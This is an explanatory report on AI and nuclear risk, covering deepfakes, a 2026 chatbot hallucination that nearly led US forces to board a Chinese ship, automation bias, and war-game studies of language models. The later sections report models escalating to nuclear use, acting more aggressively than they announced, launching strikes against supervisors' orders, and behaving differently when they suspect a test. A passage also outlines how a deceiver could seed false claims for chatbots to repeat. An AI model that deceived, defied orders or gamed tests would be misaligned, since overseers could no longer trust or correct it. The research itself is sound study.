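On the first day of the Iran war, an attack on a school in the town of Minab killed at least 168 people, many of them children. When the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other news outlets published a photograph of the destruction, social media users accused them of using an old picture from Kabul. Users asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and for hours its answers wrongly described the photograph as old and the news reports as a hoax, according to the European Broadcasting Union. Iran's embassy in Austria also posted an AI-generated image of a blood-spattered schoolbag. The embassy may have hoped to draw attention to a real atrocity, but people who wanted to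 deny the deaths could now point to a proven fake.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union used an earlier American fake to cast doubt on real evidence. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, unknowingly showed the UN misleading photographs of a bomber that the CIA had painted to look Cuban. When he presented real photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, the Soviet ambassador reminded the Security Council of the earlier photographs and refused to look at the new ones. The real photographs still persuaded most other governments. A government presenting similar evidence today would face an audience that has seen many convincing fakes.

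Discrediting the truth could be especially harmful when a government is trying to calm a crisis. Suppose a president appears on video to say that a missile launch was an accident. If the rival state's leaders or public suspect a deepfake, they may not believe a true reassurance in time for it to help.

### Dumbacher's case that deepfakes could lead to nuclear war

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, links these dangers to the launch procedure in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). An American president can order a launch alone and may have minutes to decide. If the warning system detects a threat, officials look for confirmation in secret and public sources. They may check recent statements by foreign leaders, foreign news and social media, any of which could contain a deepfake.

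After watching a convincing fake video, a president might mistake Russian missile tests for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an assault on an American ally. Dumbacher notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, and that policymakers may trust what they have seen over an intelligence report. In 2023 a deepfake convinced some people that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full mobilisation.

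A faked video can't make a satellite detect a rocket. The American warning procedure begins with sensors, and officers in 1979 and 1980 rejected false missile counts because the sensors had detected nothing. Officers would have the same reason to doubt a deepfake on its own. Governments can also use secure lines to ask each other whether a speech was real, and fact-checkers or the supposed speakers exposed the best-known public fakes within hours or days.

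But even a deepfake that would not prompt a launch by itself could change how leaders interpret a real but ambiguous signal. In the earlier example of an imperfect missile detector, a single alarm raised leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 50 percent. If a fake declaration of war had first convinced them that the chance was 1 in 100, the same alarm would raise their estimate to 91 percent. The fake would have to coincide with a false alarm, which is unlikely unless somebody can arrange both, and a second type of sensor would still reduce the danger.

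Fakes have also not always been exposed before armed forces reacted. In 2008, after a simple phone call, Pakistan's air force was flying armed patrols before anyone established that the call was a hoax. Secure channels existed at the time, but the staff didn't use them. The record may also be incomplete, since a government that had fallen for a fake would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

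No deepfake is publicly known to have convinced a leader that a nuclear attack was under way, so Dumbacher's claim that AI "can already deceive leaders into seeing an attack that isn't there" goes further than the evidence. A deepfake could plausibly contribute to a mistake during a crisis. Old footage and ordinary lies could too, though old footage can't show a particular leader announcing an attack that has just begun.

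The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published three hypothetical scenarios by Lin in which AI speeds up a nuclear crisis by distorting leaders' perceptions, contaminating intelligence and confusing the signals that nuclear states send one another. The same issue covers a real case from October 2022, when Russia claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material. Polina Sinovets argues there that this disinformation risked a war between Russia and NATO. The Slovenian government said that one of the photographs Russia published as evidence was years old and came from Slovenia's radioactive waste agency. International inspectors then visited the Ukrainian sites and found no sign of a bomb.

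### How well people and software spot fakes

People are bad at recognising fakes by eye or ear. Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 studies in 2024 and found that participants were right about 56 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. Generators have improved since then. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) still advised people to listen for flat voices and choppy sentences, but such clues become less useful as the software improves.

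Detection programs work well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on but much worse on new kinds. In 2025, Chandra and colleagues tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated online the year before. The detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower on a standard measure of accuracy than in older laboratory tests. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic experts.

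Whether software detects a fake video can depend on whether it examines the sound or the pictures. For the fake video of the Pakistani spokesman, a commercial detector rated the audio 99 percent likely to be AI-generated but the pictures only 3 percent, so a program that checked only the pictures would have passed the video as real. Alt News could also compare the fake with the original press conference, which would not be possible with a video generated entirely by AI.

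Even a good detector would raise many false alarms in wartime because so much of what it checks is real. Suppose analysts run 10,000 clips through a program in a day, of which 500 are fake. If it catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real clips, it will flag 450 fakes and 475 real clips. More than half of its warnings would be wrong, and each false alarm could help somebody discredit real evidence.

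General-purpose chatbots are a poor way to verify images, as Grok's mistake about the Minab photograph showed. In *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, Tuquero advises readers to check the sources a chatbot gives and never to rely on its conclusion alone.

### Hotlines, provenance and rapid denial

A government can often ask the person in a recording whether it is real, rather than judge by how it looks. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre advises people to verify a message through another channel they have already confirmed, which Zardari's staff failed to do. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, likewise argues for better institutional safeguards against deepfakes rather than digital ones. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has carried written messages since it opened in 1963. Its designers wanted to avoid misunderstandings in translation, but a cloned voice is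 also no use to an impostor on a text link.

Dumbacher wants better crisis communications. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, although Dumbacher writes that no hotline exists between Washington and Beijing. China doesn't always answer. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline protects against impostors only if both sides answer. It also can't stop a real official from lying, and in 2022 Russia's defence minister personally phoned several Western counterparts to make the dirty bomb claim.

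Provenance is a record of where content came from and who has changed it. Under one widely used standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the file, which anyone can use to check whether the file has been altered since. Another method hides a watermark in AI-generated content. Google's version, SynthID, showed that the Iranian embassy's schoolbag was made with Google's AI. But a forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark, and many websites strip the signed records from uploaded files, so a missing label doesn't show whether content is real or fake.

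Provenance should work better inside governments, which can control their own cameras, files and networks. The US agency that analyses satellite images already adds a notice to its reports when a machine has generated the content, and Dumbacher wants other intelligence agencies to adopt common rules for this. The rules could require a verified origin for everything shown to a president in a crisis conference, though they wouldn't cover what the president sees on a personal phone.

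Platforms can discourage fakes made for profit by withholding payment. In March 2026 X began suspending accounts from its revenue-sharing scheme, for 90 days or permanently, if they posted AI-generated war footage without saying so, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Losing advertising money would do little to deter a state that wanted to provoke its rival.

Rapid denial worked for Zelensky because he was alive, free to speak and already expecting a fake. A denial is less convincing from a government at war. According to Particle.news' *Pro-Iran AI War Fakes Flood Social Platforms, Creating a Distorted Battlefield*, US Central Command denied an Iranian claim to have hit the largest American radar in the Persian Gulf. But Central Command would also have had a reason to deny a successful strike. Independent evidence, such as satellite images from a neutral country,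 would be more convincing but take longer to obtain.

Even Zelensky's denial took far longer than the seven minutes that Blair's timeline gives a president to decide. Dumbacher therefore proposes giving intelligence officers a set time to check the information behind a decision, or making the president consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike. A required delay before a first strike would do the United States little harm in most situations, because its submarines could still retaliate after an attack. A day would have been enough to expose the 2008 hoax.

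## The false AI report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An American analyst had written the report with the help of an AI chatbot, and no enemy is known to have forged it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

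### What CNN's sources described

The analyst worked in the US military's special operations forces and had intelligence about the ship's manifest (cargo list). Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in Special Operations Command Pacific. World Socialist Web Site's *US military AI hallucination “almost started a war” with China* (2026) says only that the manifest intelligence came from that command, which is based in Hawaii.

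The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest. Its answer combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and described the cargo as nuclear weapons components. This was a hallucination, a false statement that a language model makes up and presents as fact. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

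Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN at length, including how many sources supported each claim. All four sources said the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of those two and a third source said military planes were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They then stopped the operation. The preparations are therefore fairly well supported for a story based on anonymous sources, but only one person is known to have said that the report almost started a war.

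### What is still unknown

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying and did not say where it was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its commercial voyage, which the other accounts do not mention.

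The model is also unknown. Feng (2026) reported in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article for the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The chatbot probably ran on a classified network, because it drew on secret intercepts held by the government. It could still have been a commercial model, since the Pentagon promised in its AI strategy of January 2026 to give its three million staff leading American models "at all classification levels".

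The biggest gap in the public account is what prompted the review that stopped the operation. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that CNN's story does not explain exactly how anyone discovered the error. If the military always re-examines the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, a planned safeguard worked, though very late, but if one officer happened to have doubts, the military was lucky.

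Officials have said almost nothing. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific gave CNN no comment, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a news agency's questions. By 21 September neither the US nor the Chinese government had officially commented, according to the World Socialist Web Site. No inquiry has been made public.

The two governments may have responded indirectly. On 20 September, four days before President Xi was due in Washington, the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Neither side has publicly linked the idea to the ship.

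### Where the checks failed and where one worked

The false claim passed at least four points where somebody could have stopped it. The table combines CNN's account with inferences about what should have happened at each one.

| Point | Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers | The analyst compares the answer with the original intelligence | The analyst accepted a false answer |
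| AI writes the report | The report states which conclusions came from AI | Readers apparently took it for ordinary analysis |
| The report is sent out | A colleague or supervisor reads the original intelligence | Unknown, but the error got through |
| Commanders plan the boarding | They ask for a second source before moving forces | Aircraft took off before anyone found the error |
| The boarding is about to begin | Officials examine the basis of the report | They found the error and stopped the operation |

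The report's appearance probably helped it get past the middle three. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Before language models, a clear and correctly formatted report was at least weak evidence that a trained person had spent time on the material. A model can now write one in seconds from any premise, so the format is very little evidence of the work behind it.

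Reformatting can also remove details that would make a reader suspicious. A chat window shows the question, which may have been leading, and any doubts the model expressed, but a finished report may keep only the conclusion. In this case, the mix of public and secret material could have made it look as though both kinds of source confirmed the claim, although the nuclear components apparently appeared in neither.

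### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission) or to follow the machine's advice when it is wrong (an error of commission). If the analyst could have seen from the original intelligence that the chatbot was wrong, accepting its answer was an error of commission.

Professionals make such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator for *Automation Bias* (1998). At one point an automated message falsely warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who got the message shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered seeing other signs of a fire that had not been there.

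*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how experience affects radiologists' reliance on AI suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggested ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. Experience helped a good deal, but wrong suggestions still misled experts who could see the X-rays.

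The largest study set in a military context is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Horowitz also worked with Schwartz on the Estonian scenario. The study tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some got a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answer. The study also varied how difficult the task was and whether the human or the AI was described as highly competent.

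People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This is worrying for a military that is giving AI tools to three million people, because many of them will soon have used AI enough to trust it but not enough to know how it fails. However, the participants were ordinary members of the public, and nobody's safety depended on their answers. Trained analysts might do better, or might do worse when tired and short of time.

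A language model gives fluent explanations as well as ratings, which may make it more persuasive than the aids in these experiments. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes two studies from early 2026. Researchers at Wharton, an American business school, found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, which they called "cognitive surrender". In one experiment with reasoning puzzles, access to a chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by about 15 points when they were wrong. A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as evidence confirming their beliefs would, making them more confident but bringing them "no closer to the truth".

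The Princeton result would matter if the analyst already suspected a weapons shipment and asked about one. The World Socialist Web Site says the user's prejudices "no doubt" influenced the answer, but this is a guess because the analyst's question has not been published.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That fits the analyst's mistake but not that of the commanders, who seem not to have known that AI was involved and so could hardly have trusted it too much. They trusted a colleague's report, as officers do every day. Warning them about automation bias would therefore have done little good unless the report had been labelled as involving AI.

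### A near miss, or an ordinary mistake that people caught

On one reading, AI nearly caused a clash between two nuclear powers. The military sent up aircraft because of a made-up sentence and found the mistake only at the last moment. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before.

The other reading is that bad intelligence is much older than AI and that human review worked. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. Ten years later the United States invaded Iraq partly over weapons programmes that no longer existed. Even in the Iran war, the best-known intelligence failure had causes besides AI. Investigators traced the strike on the school in Minab to an analyst's note that others missed and to computer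 systems that did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a war games specialist at Stanford University and former Air Force intelligence officer, partly agrees with both readings. She told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where it came from.

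AI also changes the number of mistakes that reviewers must catch. Suppose reviewers catch 95 percent of the false reports that are about to lead to the use of force. If ten such reports reach them in a year, they have about a 60 percent chance of catching them all. If AI makes reports easier to produce and the number rises to fifty, that chance falls to about 8 percent, even though the reviewers are just as good. These numbers are invented, and AI could also reduce the total by catching human mistakes. But one successful review is weak evidence that the next will succeed, particularly if nobody knows why this one happened.

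Human review can also become a formality. Keating cites reports by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for choosing bombing targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. By contrast, the American officials who stopped the boarding checked the intelligence behind the report.

### How far a boarding would have been from war

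The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to cause "a significant diplomatic incident", which is more plausible than a war. Two worse incidents between China and the United States did not lead to fighting. In 1999 American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and picked the wrong building. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane. China held the plane's crew for 11 days, then released them.

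Several more things would have had to go wrong before a boarding led to war. The crew might have resisted, or the boarding party might have shot someone by mistake. China's navy has kept ships near the Gulf of Aden since 2008, so a Chinese warship might then have intervened. Leaders in both countries would still have had to choose further attacks over an apology. None of the accounts mentions a change in the alert level of nuclear forces.

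The older cases are only a rough guide, because China's armed forces are far stronger than in 2001 and its leaders might feel less able to accept a humiliation. The boarding would also have taken place during a war, when an American demand to search neutral ships could look like an attack on China's trade. Still, the report almost started a crisis that might have had only a small chance of becoming a war, so saying it "almost started a war" is probably an exaggeration.

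A boarding party would also have discovered the mistake by opening the containers. If commanders had ordered a missile strike based on the same report, they might have learned the truth only after sinking the ship. A false report is more dangerous when the response destroys the evidence or cannot be undone, as with a nuclear launch.

The proposed notification system might help after an incident like this by giving Washington a quick way to explain that a machine had made a mistake, though Chinese officials might find the explanation hard to believe. It could not have prevented the boarding, because the commanders did not know the AI had made an error. The promise Biden and Xi made in 2024 would not have applied, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and people made every decision in this case.

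### What a deliberate deceiver could learn from it

The incident suggests a way for false information to enter military planning, although no enemy is known to have planted this error. The chatbot combined public material with secret intercepts. Someone who wanted the United States to stop a particular ship could publish false claims about its cargo and hope that an analyst's chatbot would repeat them, as some chatbots have repeated the Pravda network's claims.

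The deceiver would have little control over the result, because they could not know which ships an analyst would ask about, which sources the chatbot would use or whether anyone would act on the answer. But a planned deception would be harder to catch than the accident in one respect. Officials found the hallucination by checking the underlying intelligence, which evidently didn't support the report. If somebody had planted a forged manifest, officials would have found a document that matched the chatbot's report, and they would have needed a source the forger didn't control, such as a port inspection or an informant on board.

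America's rivals could make the same mistake. According to Schuler, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who was building a system with Claude to track American naval forces from public information. If a system like that misidentified a ship, Iran might attack the wrong one.

A known error can also lead people to doubt true reports. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, warned in August that adversaries' use of simple AI tools was undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). By then, an analyst in his own command had already produced a false report without enemy involvement. If a later report about a nuclear shipment is true, commanders may waste time wondering whether a chatbot made it up.

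### Standards for checking AI-written intelligence

The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require its systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and require staff to use appropriate judgement. But they do not specify what an analyst should check before sending a report. CNN found that tools and safety procedures vary across the military and the intelligence agencies, and that there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The January strategy, announced by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, emphasised speed and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

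American intelligence agencies already require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to distinguish what the sources contain from what the analyst has inferred. An AI-written report could meet the same standard if it cited the original document for each factual claim. A reader could then see that no document mentioned nuclear components. A label saying that AI helped would be easier to add, and the agency that analyses satellite images already uses one. But once most reports have such a label, readers will probably stop noticing it.

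Tian Feng, a Chinese AI specialist quoted by Feng, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. A second chatbot reading the same documents would not be an independent source. The changes that Palantir made after the Minab strike to Maven, the American military's main AI command system, may have the same weakness. Keating reports that they are meant to make Maven review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. This check could catch outdated data if newer data are in the system, but it can't replace a person who has another source.

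Checking every report thoroughly would use up much of the time that AI saves, and commanders in a war have good reasons to want speed. The amount of checking should therefore depend on what the report is for. An error in a background summary does little harm, but before a report sends armed people onto another nuclear power's ship, somebody other than its writer should read the original intelligence. The officials who stopped the boarding did this when aircraft were already in the air, and it would have taken no longer before takeoff.

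## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

The chatbot in the Chinese ship incident gave commanders false information, but a government could also ask a language model what to do in a crisis. Since 2024, researchers have tested what models choose when they play national leaders or advise them. The best-known experiment is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95 percent of Payne's games. Payne's paper gives the same figure, but it covers everything from a strike on one military target to threats against cities and all-out war. A model chose all-out nuclear war only once.

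### The rules of Payne's game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. One state had better technology and 1,944 warheads. The other had 347 warheads, a much larger army and a leader described in the instructions as unpredictable.

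On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 steps that began with complete surrender and rose through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each step a score, such as 0 for returning to the starting positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the verbal descriptions of the steps, not the scores.

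The side that chose the higher step on the ladder gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the ladder, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

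### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Each model played 13 games, including one against itself. Payne counts that game twice, once for each side, for a total of 14. The table gives the share of those 14 in which the model reached each level.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
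| Limited nuclear strike or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games, which is the 95 percent in the headlines. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne labels everything from 450 up as "tactical use", but the steps at 850 and 950 are threats against cities, which a player could make without firing anything. By Payne's count, players made such threats three times without either side having crossed the nuclear threshold. The share of games with an actual nuclear attack could therefore be as low as 17 in 21, or 81 percent. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, applies the 95 percent to nuclear signalling and threats. The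 paper gives the same percentage for games in which both sides signalled, which probably added to the confusion.

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about an expected enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because the accident rule raised its choices of 725 (several tactical strikes) and 950 (a final warning) to 1,000. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the headline these results would justify as its title and questions the design of the accident rule. Only one step remains above 950, so any accident at that level leads to all-out war. Payne's rule also turns an accident directly into an attack, whereas the accidents behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 produced bad information that people could still reject.

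Claude never reached all-out war, but 13 games are too few to show that it never would. A model that reached all-out war in 21 percent of games would still have about a one in twenty chance of avoiding it in all 13.

The models never made a concession in about 650 choices, although eight of the 30 steps were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 7 percent of choices. Nuclear escalation rarely made the opponent back down. Payne tabulated 28 turns on which a model went to 450 or above and the game continued, and the opponent de-escalated after only four of them.

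### Deception and deadlines

Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements in 84 percent of cases at the low end of the escalation ladder, but in the middle of the ladder 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Claude's written reasoning sometimes supports that reading, for example when it explained why it was going far beyond what it expected its opponent to do.

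"Deception" may be too strong for some of this. As the paper describes a turn, neither side saw the other's announcement until both had moved, so an announcement could mislead only by affecting what the opponent expected later. In GPT-5.2's attack at the end of one game, the model announced 725 and chose 725, and the accident rule caused the rest of the escalation, though Payne presents the attack as a surprise that exploited the model's reputation for restraint.

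GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. In its five open-ended games, including one against itself, it reached 450 only once, and it lost all four matches against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight matches and reached 450 in every one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude did better without a deadline, winning all six of its open-ended matches against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

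Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people rate highly, and that this sets a high threshold that enough pressure can overcome. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The games with deadlines also had more extreme stories. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, they were threatened with the overthrow of their government and told that "all options must be considered". Isolating the deadline's effect would require running the same story with and without one.

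### The first experiments, in 2024

Payne's study followed two from 2024 that tested models now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations for 14 days, with the same model playing all eight. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, including trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention that it was a simulation.

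All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and they tended to build up their armed forces even when the scenario began with no conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare. In that neutral scenario, they made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. But they made up 7 percent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

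In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play out a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, then had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. The more capable models behaved less like the experts. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The results are more mixed than Payne's summary of the study, which says the models were significantly more aggressive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let a new AI weapon choose targets, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon.

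The simulated discussions were poor, with a "farcical harmony" among the players. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the teams' decisions. This matters to a government hoping to use a model to imitate a particular foreign leader. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the experts would have avoided the nuclear steps that Payne's models took.

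### Different tests of the same model

Researchers have tested GPT-5.2 in at least three nuclear experiments, with very different results. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the model advised a nuclear-armed state on the last turn of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues instead asked eight models 76 multiple-choice questions about nuclear crises, in many versions, with real countries and no score.

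| Experiment | What nuclear use brought | How often GPT-5.2 chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Certain victory without retaliation | In all 90 English-language runs |
| Payne | Territory, at the risk of retaliation | 450 or above in 1 of 5 open-ended games and 8 of 8 with a deadline |
| Jensen and colleagues | No stated reward | In under 2% of answers |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a game offers many chances to use a weapon and a question offers only one. But the contrast is too large for that difference to explain fully. It suggests that the rules and the story matter at least as much as the model, and that there is no single rate at which AI uses nuclear weapons.

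Nuclear threats were more common in the multiple-choice test, at 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others.

The models' advice depended on the country. Averaged over the models, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test of newer models, found a difference that is harder to defend. In a scenario identical except for the countries' names, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered a strike in 10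 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, and in none of 12 when it played China against the United States. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show the bias that prompted this test.

The language a model works in can also affect whether it launches. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game and had no need to launch, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese ones. In a further test with English instructions, telling the model to reason in Japanese rather than English cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 percent. Its Japanese reasoning often included references to moral consequences and millions of lives, which the instructions had not mentioned. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language, so changing the language is not a general remedy.

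Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to make a model less aggressive. They used a small Mistral model with little safety training to repeat part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and ended its nuclear strikes. Lowering its "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, cut the score by 48 percent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature.

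That conclusion is too strong for ten runs per setting with one small model. The experiment also measured only escalation, not whether a nation achieved its aims, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well. And if fewer than fifty added words can calm a model, a few different words can presumably make it more aggressive. In the multiple-choice test, adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response raised nuclear recommendations by 4 points for GPT-5.2 and 8 for DeepSeek. Stronger reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

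### Whether the results apply outside a game

The easiest objection to these experiments is that the models may have recognised a game and played to win. Several of the models Touchent tested refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, and took part only when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic board game. Launching in a board game about a made-up resource called "oranium" does not show that a model would recommend killing real people.

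A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave better than it otherwise would. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of dangerous tasks when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 percent when it did not. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing such suspicions from a model's reasoning had at most small effects on its answers.

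For ordinary uses, developers can make models less likely to suspect a test by making tests resemble real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that this brought GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested much closer to its level in real use. But there are few real conversations about nuclear crises to imitate. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that models are probably not yet used for such high-stakes tasks, so a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it is given one. Nuclear experiments may therefore exaggerate or understate the danger, and nobody can yet tell which.

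Payne's scoring is a more specific problem. The player who took the higher step always gained territory, so a concession could only lose ground, and the rule about threats against cities gave players a reason to use a small nuclear weapon first. The models didn't see the scores, but they saw the territory change after every turn. Their refusal to concede may partly be a sensible response to the rules, but not entirely, because the three models behaved differently under the same rules, and GPT-5.2 often stayed restrained while it was losing.

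In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear states. At first, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had led them to expect escalation. League and Dawson then raised the stakes, partly by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. A War on the Rocks commentary praised Payne's design but rejected the sweeping conclusion that AI in military decision systems must create dangerous new paths to escalation.

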